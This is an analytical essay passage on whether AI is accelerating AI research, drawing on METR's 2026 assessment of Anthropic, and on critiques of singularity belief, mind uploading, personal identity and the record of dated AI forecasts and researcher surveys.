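The strongest evidence that the loop has started comes from inside one company. METR staff, equivalent to two and a half full-time people, worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026. They interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data on benchmarks, computing power and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

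METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. The estimate is highly uncertain, and METR would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times.

The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch index. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95 percent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Naam quotes a rule of thumb from Epoch that every five points on the index correspond to one doubling of the time horizon. Steady growth in the score therefore means exponential growth in the horizon, and the faster rise means the doubling time has almost halved, which is a trend break if it lasts.

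The result depends on unreleased models. The blogger Zvi notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone who looks only at released models can still argue that progress jumped once, at Mythos, and otherwise continued at the same pace. Anthropic's own figure without the newest internal models was about 1.7.

The figure also depends on the analysis. According to Bot Mutiny, METR got between 1.1 and 2.9 with other reasonable choices, and 1.4 when it included models from every developer. METR suggests the lower figure may arise because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. Progress before October 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make ordinary progress afterwards look fast.

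METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80 percent of the current acceleration. No experiment supports this number, because there is no version of Anthropic working without AI to compare against. METR reached it partly by ruling out other explanations, and is confident that Anthropic did not simply start increasing its training computation faster. It also thinks other causes played a large role in late 2025.

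Hyperdimensional's *Iron Makes Iron* reports that some researchers at rival companies were unconvinced, complaining that the study lacks rigour and that spending on computing power has grown even faster than capabilities. METR's finding on training addresses only part of the second complaint, because companies also spend heavily on computers for experiments and for running their AI researchers.

The public can't settle the dispute, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, said that a full account of what drives the speed-up would be commercially sensitive and could help others go faster, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). That is a reasonable motive, but the secrecy means readers must take METR's word for much of the case. METR adds that much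 of the hidden evidence has several plausible interpretations.

There is little sign that Anthropic overstated the acceleration before METR's review. In its public risk report in August, the company said that AI had not yet sped up research by a factor of 2. From the private version, METR calculated that one of Anthropic's main indicators implied a factor of 1.97 (Brinsa, *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, 2026). METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) finds it plausible that the July models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

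### How strong the loop is

METR's report came out on 5 November, and the AI Futures Project shortened its forecasts five days later. Zvi's *Quickly, There's No Time* describes the update as a response to the report. The basic inference is that if AI has nearly doubled the pace, progress that would have taken four years takes about two, or less if better models raise the pace further. METR saw no sign of a serious bottleneck in the next twelve months, though its view of the bottlenecks changed several times during the study and it has little confidence in its current view.

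Naam, looking at much the same industry, calculates that the loop would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger just to sustain itself. He expects very rapid progress, but no runaway without a conceptual breakthrough. Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there’s an intelligence explosion?* summarises his reasons: AI can do only short pieces of research alone, each gain in capability brings a smaller speed-up than the last, further acceleration needs exponentially more money and computing power, and in September there was no sign that progress was accelerating.

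Yudkowsky's strong claim depends on the average number of further improvements that each improvement triggers, which has to reach 1 for the loop to sustain itself. If the number is 0.5, each improvement that people would have made anyway leads to half an improvement more, then a quarter, and so on, for a total of two, counting the original. The pace of progress therefore doubles and stays at that level.

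The same arithmetic can be used to estimate the loop's strength from METR's estimates. The table assumes AI causes 80 percent of the acceleration, follow-on improvements arrive quickly, and progress from all other sources stays steady.

| Pace compared with before | Pace due to AI alone | Further improvements per improvement | How many times too weak |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 (METR's low figure) | 1.24 | 0.19 | 5.2 |
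| 1.9 (index scores) | 1.72 | 0.42 | 2.4 |
| 3 (METR's high figure) | 2.6 | 0.62 | 1.6 |

On this simple model, all of METR's figures imply that the loop is too weak to sustain itself today. If Naam's factor of 5 to 10 measures the same thing, it corresponds to AI speeding up progress by 11 to 25 percent. The low end of METR's range would then nearly meet the high end of Naam's, but METR's central estimate would be about three times that high end. According to Zvi, the forecaster Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of 15 to 30 percent this year, so Naam's implied figure was not unusual in September.

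The first input the two sides disagree on is how much AI has already sped up research. Naam relied on public trends and on what OpenAI's models could do alone. The AI Futures Project relies on METR's estimate, which includes unreleased models and counts the help AI gives human researchers. The newer evidence favours the AI Futures Project here, and Naam's premise that progress had not accelerated now looks wrong for at least one company.

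They also disagree about what happens next. The table treats the strength of the loop as fixed, but it could rise as models take over more of the work. At 0.7 the pace would be 3.3 times the old one, at 0.9 it would be ten times, and at 1 the formula would set no limit. TasteVal's three-month doubling time is some evidence for a rise. Diminishing returns would work against a rise, and the economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas find them in the data. Their analysis, which Noahpinion also summarises, finds that AI progress has accelerated but each unit of it has required more resources, and that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find. Diminishing returns make an explosion less likely but don't rule it out.

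A third disagreement is over how much extra copies of an AI researcher help. Models of an intelligence explosion usually assume that a million AI researchers achieve far more than a thousand. In Naam's *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, experiments with up to about 100 agents show that extra agents finish work sooner but add less and less to the difficulty of the problems they can solve. If that holds for AI research, the parameter *a* in the growth equation is much lower than most models assume. However, his curves for a billion agents are extrapolated from very small groups. Many people also credit a large swarm of agents with OpenAI's solution of the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow.

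### Research that a computer can check

Anthropic's index, METR's coding tasks and most other benchmarks consist of problems whose answers are easy to check. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable tasks and its performance on open-ended ones. They take the automation of AI research seriously but don't assume that it leads to superintelligence.

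If they are right about the chasm, a doubling of the pace on well-specified tasks may overstate overall progress. One plausible reason for such a gap is that developers can generate huge numbers of math or coding problems, keep those with answers a computer confirms, and train the next model on them. Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* argues that this works much less well where nobody can check the answers automatically, and that a lack of suitable data could slow self-improvement.

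Some AI research tasks are easy to check, such as making a program run faster. In one of its recurring tests, Anthropic has each new model speed up some training code, and the result rose from about three times the original speed with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 to about 52 times with Mythos Preview in April 2026, according to Tom's Hardware. Deciding which line of research will matter in two years is much harder to check, and TASTE suggests that models are still worse than experienced researchers at predicting what other researchers would choose.

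The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel thinks the checkable part may be enough. In a passage that Noahpinion quotes, he argues that AI research resembles the mathematics at which AI suddenly became so good, because both reward persistence in collecting many easy gains. TasteVal partly supports him, since its tasks are open-ended but the experiments have measurable results. As of July, OpenAI's 15-minute tasks counted against him. Unlike mathematics, AI research also needs large experiments.

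Researchers could learn most from repeating METR's study on later models. A single measurement showing that the pace has doubled is consistent with the start of an explosion, but also with a loop that has reached its full effect and will never sustain itself. If Anthropic's models are much better a year from now and it still improves them at about twice the old rate, Naam will have been right about the loop, though he underestimated its first effects. If the pace has risen to four or five times the old rate without a matching rise in spending, the loop will have grown stronger with each generation of models, as Good's argument requires.

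## The charge that the singularity is a hope of personal survival

People believed in the singularity for decades before anyone could measure whether AI was speeding up AI research, and critics have long suspected that the real attraction was the prospect of not dying. They charge that belief in the singularity has the structure of a religion, that people hold it without evidence, and that fear of death causes it. These claims need separate answers, because a belief can resemble a religion and still have good evidence behind it, and a belief caused by fear can still be true.

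### What advocates say about death

Kurzweil has always been open about his hopes. "We will be able to live as long as we want," he wrote in *The Six Epochs*, adding that this is subtly different from saying we will live forever. Even if ageing stopped and everyone kept a young adult's risk of dying, about 1 in 1,000 a year, some 60 percent of people would live another 500 years but fewer than 1 percent would live another 5,000.

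He has to stay alive until the technology arrives, and he works hard at it. In 2005 he was taking 250 supplements a day, and a profile by the novelist Cory Doctorow on the Lifeboat Foundation's website credits him with curing his own diabetes.

*Machines of Loving Grace*, a chapter of the science writer Becker's book *More Everything Forever* (2025), collects Kurzweil's later statements. In 2024 Kurzweil said that by 2029 diligent people would get back a year of life for every year that passed, and later more than a year. Asked whether anyone in the audience would live to 500, he said, "Absolutely." In 2009 he had predicted that by 2024 technology could return him to a biological age of forty, which doesn't seem to have happened. The demographers Jim Oeppen and James Vaupel calculated in 2002 that life expectancy in the longest-lived countries had risen by about three months a year since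 1840. Kurzweil's 2029 prediction requires roughly four times that rate, and for adults rather than newborns.

Kurzweil also wants to bring back his father, a musician who died of a heart attack in 1970, when Kurzweil was 22. He has kept fifty boxes of his father's letters, music and bills. He expects an AI to combine them with DNA from the grave and with memories that tiny robots will extract from the brains of people who knew him. He argues that the result would be more like his father than his father would be if he were alive. Meanwhile, he has fed his father's writings into a language model and asked it questions. When he asked about the meaning of life, the answer was "Love". Becker thinks the replies could have come from any chatbot.

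*Software Immortals*, a critique of the idea that people could live on as software, discusses several other advocates who have gone further (Proudfoot, 2012). Moravec wrote in 1988 that anyone with enough copies of their mind in enough places would be very unlikely to die permanently, and that superintelligent machines might one day resurrect the dead in large numbers. The physicist Frank Tipler claimed that science now offers the same consolations about death that religion once did. Bostrom considers any death before the heat death of the universe premature, provided the life is good.

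### The religious comparison

Proudfoot calls this outlook "techno-supernaturalism" and sets its promises beside much older ones.

| Religious doctrine | Counterpart |
|---|---|
| An immaterial soul | The mind as a program (Tipler) |
| God raises the dead | Superintelligent machines simulate the dead (Moravec) |
| A "spiritual body" after death | A simulated body that never dies (Tipler) |
| A heaven beyond our understanding | Bliss beyond human feelings (Bostrom) |
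| God | A universe saturated with intelligence (Kurzweil) |

People in the industry make the comparison with religion themselves. Kurzweil calls becoming non-biological "an essentially spiritual undertaking". The computer scientist Jaron Lanier began to criticise the religious side of AI because people in the industry kept talking about transcendence, according to The Frailest Thing's *Algorithms Who Art in Apps, Hallowed Be Thy Code*.

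The religion scholar Robert Geraci argues in *The Popular Appeal of Apocalyptic AI* that belief in uploading and transcendent machines results from Jewish and Christian ideas about the end of the world. Geraci and Robinson recount that he traced the structure of Moravec's and Kurzweil's claims to texts such as 4 Ezra and the Book of Revelation. He also notes that other approaches to AI are common in Japan. Comparing cultures is a good way to test such a causal claim, but Japan differs from the West in much more than religion, so religion may not explain the difference.

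The English philosopher John Gray makes a related case in *The Immortalization Commission* (2011), which describes Bolsheviks who hoped that science would raise the dead. He treats Kurzweil's singularity as a later version of the same hope.

The novelist Charles Stross proposed a more specific ancestor, the nineteenth-century Russian Orthodox thinker Nikolai Fyodorov. According to Boing Boing (2011), Fyodorov wanted humanity to unite against death, make everyone immortal, resurrect all the dead, and settle the oceans and space to make room for them. New Lines Magazine's *The Russian Ascetic Who Reached for Immortality* credits his theories with spurring the space race and Silicon Valley's efforts to end ageing. The New Atlantis sees interesting similarities but is wary of claiming any influence. That caution seems right for the singularity, because Good's argument needs only the premise that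 machines can design machines, which anyone could reach without having heard of Fyodorov.

Some people do seem to have exchanged one faith for another. In *God in the Machine*, O'Gieblyn (2017) describes becoming absorbed in Kurzweil's ideas after losing her evangelical faith. Stross later said, in an interview carried by Black Belt News Network, that technologically minded former Christians had reinvented religion. The anthropologist Beth Singler finds religious narratives even in communities that openly deride religion and aim to perfect human rationality.

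None of this is much evidence about whether the singularity will happen. When a member of the forum LessWrong posted Stross's article (jfm, 2011, *[LINK] Charlie Stross*), one commenter pointed out that Pythagoras was a vegetarian and asked whether all geometers must therefore be vegetarians. Another thought the history would matter only if modern believers had also inherited some of Fyodorov's mistakes.

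Proudfoot's comparison is useful for that reason. Philosophers have long asked how a soul without a body could be the person who died, and she argues that a program without a body raises the same difficulty. Szabo also called the singularity basically a religious idea, but his technical objections don't depend on that claim.

### Bringsjord's charge of faith without evidence

Bringsjord and Bringsjord, in *Belief in The Singularity is Fideistic*, argue that believers are fideists, people who think they may believe something without evidence or even against it. One of the two is Selmer Bringsjord, who also argued that computers can never rise above their class of machine. The charge of fideism runs roughly as follows:

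1. Some claims are "weighty and unseen", meaning that they assert something momentous that nobody can yet observe. That the singularity will come within a century is one of them.
2. There are three possible standards for believing such a claim. Rationalists require a deductive argument, empiricists require direct perception of the thing itself, and fideists require neither.
3. The deductive arguments for the singularity fail.
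4. What we can perceive counts against it, because a sharp toddler is far better at conversation than any computer.
5. Belief in the singularity therefore meets only the fideist standard, which has no place in science.

The fourth step is out of date. It was a fair observation in 2011, but computers can now hold long conversations on almost any subject, which few toddlers can do. If such facts counted against the singularity then, they should count in its favour now, though not by much, because fluent conversation is still a long way from an intelligence explosion.

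The second step was never sound. Astronomers predict a total solar eclipse over southern England in September 2090. Nobody can see it yet or deduce it from self-evident truths. Like most scientific forecasts, the prediction depends on past observations and a theory that has worked many times before. Bringsjord and Bringsjord allow weaker versions of each standard, but a version loose enough to admit the eclipse prediction would also have to admit evidence about trends in AI. They would then need to show that this evidence is poor, rather than that none exists.

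Vinge replied that pure reason is of little use outside mathematics. He suggested considering several scenarios and watching for early signs of each.

The word "fideist" doesn't fit most believers either. As another LessWrong commenter put it, a fideist thinks evidence is unnecessary, whereas most people who expect a singularity think they need evidence and have it. They may be wrong about that, but it wouldn't make them fideists.

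Proudfoot's version of the charge is narrower and more successful, because it concerns immortality rather than AI. Kurzweil holds that a person is a pattern of information, so preserving the pattern preserves the person. But he also concedes that a copy of his pattern made while he was alive would not be him, even if he were then destroyed, which conflicts with his theory. Kurzweil acknowledges the dilemma but keeps the theory, which Proudfoot describes as believing something he can see is false.

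That criticism is a little harsh, since physicists have worked for a century with two theories, relativity and quantum mechanics, that they can't fully reconcile. But experiments have confirmed predictions of both theories, while nobody has confirmed anything about surviving as a pattern.

### Fear of death as a cause

Terror management theory, in psychology, holds that awareness of death would cripple people with terror if they did not protect themselves with beliefs, including beliefs in immortality and powerful protectors. Proudfoot suggests that the singularity can work as an updated therapy of this kind, with neuroscience and AI in place of revelation. She does not test this idea, and she notes in a footnote that it would not show the singularity hypothesis to be false.

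Becker makes the best case for the charge against one individual, Kurzweil. Kurzweil has said that his father's death first led him to think about what future technology could do, and Becker ends his description of the promised world by observing that in it "nobody's dad would die". Besides grief, Becker sees a wish for total control, and he thinks the idea is convenient for developers, who need not feel responsible for a future they call inevitable. He spends most of the chapter on Kurzweil's evidence, arguing that exponential trends always end, so his criticism doesn't depend on being right about the motives.

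The science journalist John Horgan has dismissed the singularity as an escapist fantasy. When he put this to Yudkowsky in a 2016 interview (Horgan, *AI Visionary Eliezer Yudkowsky on the Singularity, Bayesian Brains and Closet Goblins*), Yudkowsky answered that nobody can forecast facts about the world by psychoanalysing people. Yudkowsky's outlook in the interview did not sound escapist, since he described working to an unknown deadline and saw almost no hope that any law could delay AI for long.

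Hope is an even worse explanation for other believers. Popular Science's *The End Is A.I* calls the singularity science fiction's "faith-based initiative", but it opens with Vinge's 1993 forecast that the human era would end shortly after superhuman intelligence arrived. Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI from human feedback, long expected AI to take off fairly gradually and developers to make it safe. In September 2026 he warned of an irreversible loss of control in the very near term and said, "Most people could die", according to Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (2026). He also announced that he was joining OpenAI's nonprofit safety team to reduce the risks. A wish for comfort would hardly explain why he became more pessimistic.

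This reply has limits because religious accounts of the end of the world also contain destruction, so a forecast of doom can have a religious structure too. People can also both fear AI and hope that a safe version will save them. Yudkowsky, for instance, has signed up for cryonics, the freezing of the dead in the hope that later technology can revive them.

The charge fits Kurzweil and Tipler well, since both put the defeat of death near the centre of their work. It fits Moravec and Bostrom only in part. Moravec accepted that repeated upgrades would make each of us "a completely changed being", which he compared to dying bit by bit. Bostrom thinks posthumans would be worth creating even if they weren't the same people as the humans they came from. The charge hardly fits Vinge, who treated very long lives as one possibility alongside extinction, and it doesn't fit Christiano at all.

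### What survival would require

Suppose Kurzweil's forecasts for hardware all come true. That alone would keep nobody alive. To survive by uploading, a person would also need all of the following to be true:

1. A scan can record everything about the brain that matters.
2. A computer can reproduce what the brain does with it.
3. The resulting simulation is conscious.
4. The simulation is the same person.
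5. Someone makes it before the person dies, or from remains that are good enough.

If each of these had a 50 percent chance, given the ones before it, the chance of all five would be about 3 percent. Faster computers help mainly with the second and can't help with the fourth.

Brain scanning is already behind Kurzweil's schedule. He predicted that in the 2020s we would observe all the relevant activity of neurons from inside the living brain. According to Becker, the best non-invasive scans of living brains in 2024 were not much sharper than those of 2000, and nobody can see even hundreds of synapses (the connections between neurons) at work in a living person. In *Mind Uploading*, Chalmers (2014) describes freezing a brain, cutting it into thin layers and recording the neurons and connections in each, a method that might come sooner but destroys the original brain.

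Nobody knows how much detail such a recording needs. Proudfoot complains that Kurzweil and Moravec never say clearly whether to copy atoms, neurons or the computations that neurons perform. The forecast depends heavily on the answer. Becker cites a 2008 study in which Sandberg and Bostrom say the brain's computing power could be ten million times Kurzweil's highest estimate. If performance per dollar doubles every two and a half years, as it did for graphics processors until 2021, a ten-million-fold increase takes 58 years.

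Kurzweil expects microscopic robots to do the scanning. They would be molecular machines like those the engineer Eric Drexler proposed in 1986, with tiny gears and arms that put atoms in place. The chemist Richard Smalley objected in 2003 that pushing two molecules together does not make them react as intended. Fraser Stoddart, who shared a Nobel Prize for work on molecular machines, told Becker that designs borrowed from cars and bicycles make no sense at that scale.

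An advocate can answer that a superintelligence would solve such problems in a way chemists have not thought of. It might, but survival would then depend on an intelligence explosion happening first and on the machines choosing to help us. Tipler thinks they would feel obliged to resurrect us because our efforts made them possible. Proudfoot replies that they may feel no more obligation to us than we feel to millipedes.

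For people who died long ago, a further problem is that the information about them may be gone. Moravec hoped that future machines would work out the past from clues scattered through the solar system, but Proudfoot points out that the same clues would fit any number of different pasts. Kurzweil's fifty boxes have the same weakness, because many possible men could have written those letters and differed in what they never wrote down.

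Chalmers takes such reconstruction seriously but notes that our successors may not want to rebuild everyone. He plans to write about uploading, hoping they will reconstruct him to prove him wrong.

### Whether the copy would be conscious

Some philosophers hold that only living things can be conscious. Others, called functionalists, think consciousness depends on how a system's parts affect one another, so silicon would work as well as neurons. Chalmers leans towards functionalism, partly because nobody can explain how either neurons or silicon would produce consciousness, so the lack of an explanation is no reason to favour neurons.

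His main argument uses gradual replacement. Imagine that tiny devices replace your neurons one at a time, and that each sends exactly the signals the old neuron would have sent. Your behaviour never changes, and at the end your brain is entirely artificial. Chalmers sees three possibilities for your consciousness along the way:

- It vanishes suddenly. Then there must be one neuron, or one part of a neuron, whose replacement switches off a complete mind. That seems very unlikely.
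- It fades gradually. Then at some stage you see only in black and white, say, while you sincerely describe the colours of a sunset. You would be badly wrong about your own experience even though nothing in your reasoning had gone wrong.
- It stays. Chalmers finds this by far the most plausible.

If Chalmers is right, a good enough simulation of the whole brain would be conscious too. People often object that a simulated rainstorm isn't wet. Chalmers answers that a simulated computer really is a computer. He thinks consciousness, like being a computer, depends on how a system is organised, whereas wetness depends on what it is made of.

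The argument assumes that a device can imitate a neuron perfectly, which might be false if neurons do something no computer can calculate. Performing the experiment also would not settle the matter, because the replacements guarantee that you would say "I'm still conscious" in all three cases. Chalmers is probably right that most people would be convinced once their friends had partly artificial brains and behaved normally, but that would not show that the friends were conscious.

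### Whether the copy would be you

A conscious copy could still be somebody else. Chalmers imagines a scan that leaves the original unharmed, resulting in two people, BioDave with the old brain and DigiDave in the computer. BioDave still has Dave's house and friends, and nearly everyone would say that he is Dave and DigiDave is a copy. DigiDave would be exactly the same if the scan had destroyed the brain, so it is hard to see why BioDave's death should turn DigiDave into Dave. If it doesn't, Dave dies in a destructive scan even though the copy is conscious.

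One proposed solution is that a person continues as whichever later being is most closely connected to them. DigiDave is then Dave only if BioDave is gone. Many philosophers find this unacceptable because it makes a person's survival depend on what happens to somebody else.

The other solution is to treat the scan as a division of the person. The philosopher Derek Parfit argued that if one person's brain were split between two bodies, the original could survive as both without being identical to either, and that this kind of survival is what matters. The drawback, as Proudfoot states, is that whatever survives my death is then not me.

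She also shows why the copies can't all be the same person as the original. If A is the same person as B and the same person as C, then B and C must be the same person, even if B lives online and C inhabits a robot near another star. Making only one copy at a time would avoid this problem in practice, but the logic would be unchanged. Moravec wants many copies anyway, because they are supposed to make permanent death very unlikely.

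Gradual replacement suggests instead that Dave could survive uploading. Suppose surgeons replace 1 percent of his brain each month for a hundred months. It is hard to believe that any single operation kills him, and if none does, the fully artificial Dave is still Dave. Chalmers then shortens the process to hours, minutes and seconds. If Dave survives a replacement that takes a few seconds, it seems he should also survive one that happens all at once. But replacing everything at once is destructive uploading, which the story of BioDave and DigiDave seemed to show would kill him.

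The two arguments can't both be right. Someone who doubts uploading can reply that the intermediate stages preserve the person, as with a ship whose owner replaces its planks one by one. Chalmers is reasonably confident that gradual uploading is a form of survival. He leans towards thinking that destructive uploading is too, but would hesitate before trying it.

His colleagues are no more certain. A 2009 survey asked 931 philosophers whether a person would survive a machine that destroys them and builds an exact duplicate elsewhere out of new matter. Of those surveyed, 38 percent said the person would survive, 31 percent said the person would die, and the rest took neither side.

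Upgrades raise the problem again. Proudfoot argues that if a person is nothing but a pattern, changing the pattern ends that person and starts another, so a supposed immortal who kept learning would really be a series of very short-lived people. Tipler answers that the old and new patterns need only be similar enough to count as the same person. But many small changes can add up to a pattern nothing like the first. The first and last patterns would then have to be the same person, because each step preserved identity, even though they are too different to count as the same person under Tipler's rule.

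Ordinary lives contain such chains too, since a woman of eighty has little in common with the girl she was at five. Those who think a person is a living body can reply that her body has continued throughout, but someone who plans to leave the body behind cannot give that answer.

### What a motive can show

Good opened his 1965 paper by saying that the survival of humanity depended on building an ultraintelligent machine early. By 1998, according to James Barrat's book *Our Final Invention*, he suspected that "extinction" would have been a better word than "survival". His move from hope to fear did not change the strength of the argument that machines could design better machines.

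A forecaster's motives matter more when we have to rely on his judgement. If he would announce that immortality is twenty years away whatever the evidence, we should ignore the announcement. But we shouldn't treat it as a sign that he is wrong, because people sometimes hope for things that are going to happen. Anyone can check the price of computing without trusting Kurzweil. Which events count as milestones in history, or how much of a brain one has to copy, is much more a matter of opinion, so a strong wish can more easily influence the answer.

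The same discount for motive applies to executives who sell AI, researchers whose funding depends on its dangers, and sceptics who would prefer that machines never do their jobs. It can't settle the dispute, because every side includes people with a motive. Whether the hope of survival has led forecasters to predict earlier dates is an empirical question, and comparing those dates with the forecasters' ages can help answer it.

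## Surveys, dated forecasts and tests of wishful thinking

A singularity forecast can turn out too early or too late only if it gives a date and an event people would recognise. The best-known forecasters mostly gave these for an earlier milestone, such as human-level AI, and left the singularity itself vague.

### Dated forecasts

| Forecaster | Prediction | How to check it | December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
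| Turing, 1950 | By about 2000, a typical judge will have no more than a 70 percent chance of spotting the machine after five minutes | Run the test | 14 to 25 years late, depending on which test one accepts |
| Good, 1965 | An ultraintelligent machine, more likely than not, in the twentieth century | Compare it with the best people at every intellectual activity | Failed |
| Moravec, 1988 | Computers equal to a brain for $10 million by 2010 and $1,000 by 2030; robots with human intelligence common by about 2038 | The price of computing; what robots can do | Hardware early, robots undecided |
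| Vinge, 1993 | Superhuman intelligence, probably between 2005 and 2030 | As for Good | Undecided, four years left |
| Kurzweil, 1999 | Human-level AI by 2029 | The Turing test | Undecided, three years left |
| Kurzweil, 2005 | The singularity in 2045 | Only the computing power has a number | Undecided |

Good had said only that his machine would more likely than not be built, so one miss proves little about his forecast. Vinge was right that the singularity would not happen before 2005.

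Moravec's hardware forecast did best because it was about a price. He put the brain at about 10<sup>13</sup> operations a second. Virginia Tech built a machine of that speed for about $5 million in 2003, and a graphics card that costs well under $1,000 is now faster. His success depends on his figure for the brain, which is a hundredth of Hutter's lowest estimate. The hardware also did not bring the robots he predicted, because the software was lacking.

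Kurzweil's forecast of a singularity in 2045 is the hardest to check. AI Impacts finds it unclear whether he means a particular event. If computers became as powerful as he expects but life went on much as before, his singularity forecast would be wrong even though his hardware forecast was right.

### The bet on the Turing test

Kurzweil's date of 2029 is easier to test because he put money on it. Mitchell Kapor, the founder of the software company Lotus, bet him that no computer would pass the Turing test by 2029. They agreed on the rules in April 2002, and these appear in Kurzweil (2002), *A wager on the Turing test*. The bet was meant to be the first of the long-term bets that the Long Now Foundation administers. The stakes of $20,000 go to the Electronic Frontier Foundation if Kapor wins and to the Kurzweil Foundation if Kurzweil wins, according to *Bet 1* (2002).

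The test is much harder than Turing's five minutes. Three judges each interview four candidates, the computer and three people, by text for two hours apiece, which makes 24 hours of conversation. Each judge then decides which candidates are human and ranks all four from least to most human. To pass, the computer has to convince at least two judges that it is human. Its median rank must also be at least as high as that of two of the three people. A session includes at least three such trials, according to the terms quoted in *Will Ray Kurzweil win his 2029 Turing Test bet with Mitchell Kapor?*

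In 2014 a chatbot called Eugene Goostman, which posed as a 13-year-old Ukrainian boy, fooled a third of its judges in five-minute chats, and the organisers announced that it had passed the Turing test. According to *How hard should the Turing test be?* (2014), Kurzweil found the program lacking, posted a transcript and predicted a long period of dubious claims. This is slight evidence that he does not accept every claim that favours his dates.

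By 2025 a language model could pass a short Turing test. Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen had judges talk for five minutes to a person and a language model at the same time. When the researchers told GPT-4.5 to adopt a particular personality, the judges picked it as the human 73 percent of the time. A two-hour test with a well-prepared judge gives a model far more chances to make a mistake.

Forecasters lean towards Kurzweil. Barnett (2020), in *Before 2030, will an AI complete the Turing Test*, asked users of the forecasting site Metaculus, and in October 2025 they gave an 85 percent chance that a computer would pass before 2030. The forecast depends heavily on the exact rules. On a related question about a long test with hostile, well-informed judges, their median date was May 2029, which implies a chance not much above one half.

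Whoever wins the bet, the result will only roughly indicate whether human-level AI exists. A judge can ask the candidates to multiply two long numbers, and the computer has to answer slowly to pass as human. A system could outperform people at most intellectual work and still lose Kurzweil his bet because it failed to conceal its abilities.

### Forecasts that AI would stall

Unlike most sceptics, Kapor gave a date for his prediction. Mistakes are harder to see in predictions without dates. Aaronson is unusual in having assessed his own past predictions.

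In a 2009 conversation with Yudkowsky, Aaronson said he knew of no principle that ruled out superhuman AI, but that for all he knew it might take thousands of years. In *On being wrong about AI*, a December 2023 post, he admitted that he should have thought harder about the chance of AI starting to transform civilisation within a decade. In his defence, he pointed out that Yudkowsky had expected somebody to discover a revolutionary key to AI, whereas progress came from making neural networks larger. Even with hindsight, Aaronson knew of no principle that would have let him predict this.

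He had thought that "thousands of years" expressed complete uncertainty. He decided that he had been wrong to place the burden of proof only on people who expected dramatic change. Someone who has no idea when something will happen has no grounds for assuming it won't happen soon. This point also weakens Thorstad's demand for extraordinary evidence, at least if people treat a lack of such evidence as a reason to plan for business as usual.

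Aaronson conceded that Kurzweil had foreseen the rise of neural networks better than nearly everyone. He had ignored Kurzweil because dates like 2045 seemed too precise to come from any sound method. Peter Norvig, co-author of the standard AI textbook, replied that he was also torn. Some of Kurzweil's forecasts looked wildly optimistic to him, but many earlier ones had come true, and Kurzweil's record was better than his own. However, when Stuart Armstrong, a researcher who studies AI forecasts, had volunteers grade Kurzweil's 1999 predictions for 2019, they judged about a quarter true or mostly true and about two thirds false or mostly false.

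Other sceptics were wrong over shorter periods. In 2014 Rémi Coulom, who wrote one of the best Go programs, guessed that a machine would need about ten more years to beat the top players, but it took only two. Gary Marcus published the essay *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall* in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT came out. He was right that such systems would keep making things up, but progress did not stall. *2025 in AI predictions* includes a self-assessment by someone who had expected language models to keep failing at a word puzzle with exact rules about repetition, and who admitted to having underestimated them.

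In a comment on Aaronson's post, the physicist Mark Srednicki wrote that he had seen no sign of even human-level AI being close. He said he would be impressed by an AI that found the "elementary" proof of the prime number theorem from elementary facts alone. Less than three years later, Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpöge proved the Riemann hypothesis, a far deeper statement about the primes. This did not quite meet Srednicki's test, because Claude could draw on all of modern mathematics. Zvi's *AI #196* reports that Aaronson responded to the recent run of proofs with a single exclamation, repeated four times.

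People who took AI very seriously often underestimated its pace too. In 2020 the researcher Ajeya Cotra compared the computation needed to train an AI with several measures of what brains and evolution had used, and put even odds on transformative AI by about 2050. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* reports that her model and a later one by Tom Davidson both underestimated the annual growth of effective computing power, which counts better algorithms as well as more chips.

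Sceptics of AI forecasts were right for about half a century. Good's 1965 forecast was wrong, and so was that of the economist and AI pioneer Herbert Simon, who wrote in the same year that machines would do any work a man can do within twenty years. Since neural networks took off around 2012, the sceptics have mostly been wrong.

### What AI researchers expect

Surveys of ordinary researchers are a useful check on famous forecasters, who are few and have strong views. In 2016 Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed people who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences, and released the results in 2017. They asked how likely it was that a version of Good's argument was broadly correct. In this version, once AI does nearly all research, the feedback could make technological progress more than ten times faster within five years. Of those who answered, 29 percent thought the argument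 likely or quite likely to be broadly correct, 21 percent thought the chance about even, and 50 percent thought it unlikely or quite unlikely.

The same group's median estimate was only a 10 percent chance that machines would be vastly better than people at everything within two years of human-level AI.

Grace and her colleagues have repeated the survey with more people. The last column gives the year by which respondents thought there was an even chance that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers.

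| Survey | Responses | Response rate | Even chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 21 percent | 2061 |
| 2022 | 738 | 17 percent | 2060 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 15 percent | 2047 |

The forecast date hardly changed over six years, then moved 13 years closer in a single year, just after the release of ChatGPT. In 2023 researchers also gave a 10 percent chance of such machines by 2027. The low response rates could bias these results, because people with strong opinions about the future of AI may be more willing to answer.

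The wording of the question matters even more. The 2023 survey also asked when machines would be able to do every occupation, and the even-odds date for that was 2116. This is 69 years later than the date for machines doing every task better and more cheaply than people, though a machine that could do that could presumably do every job too. The median deserves little weight when a slight change in the question moves it that far.

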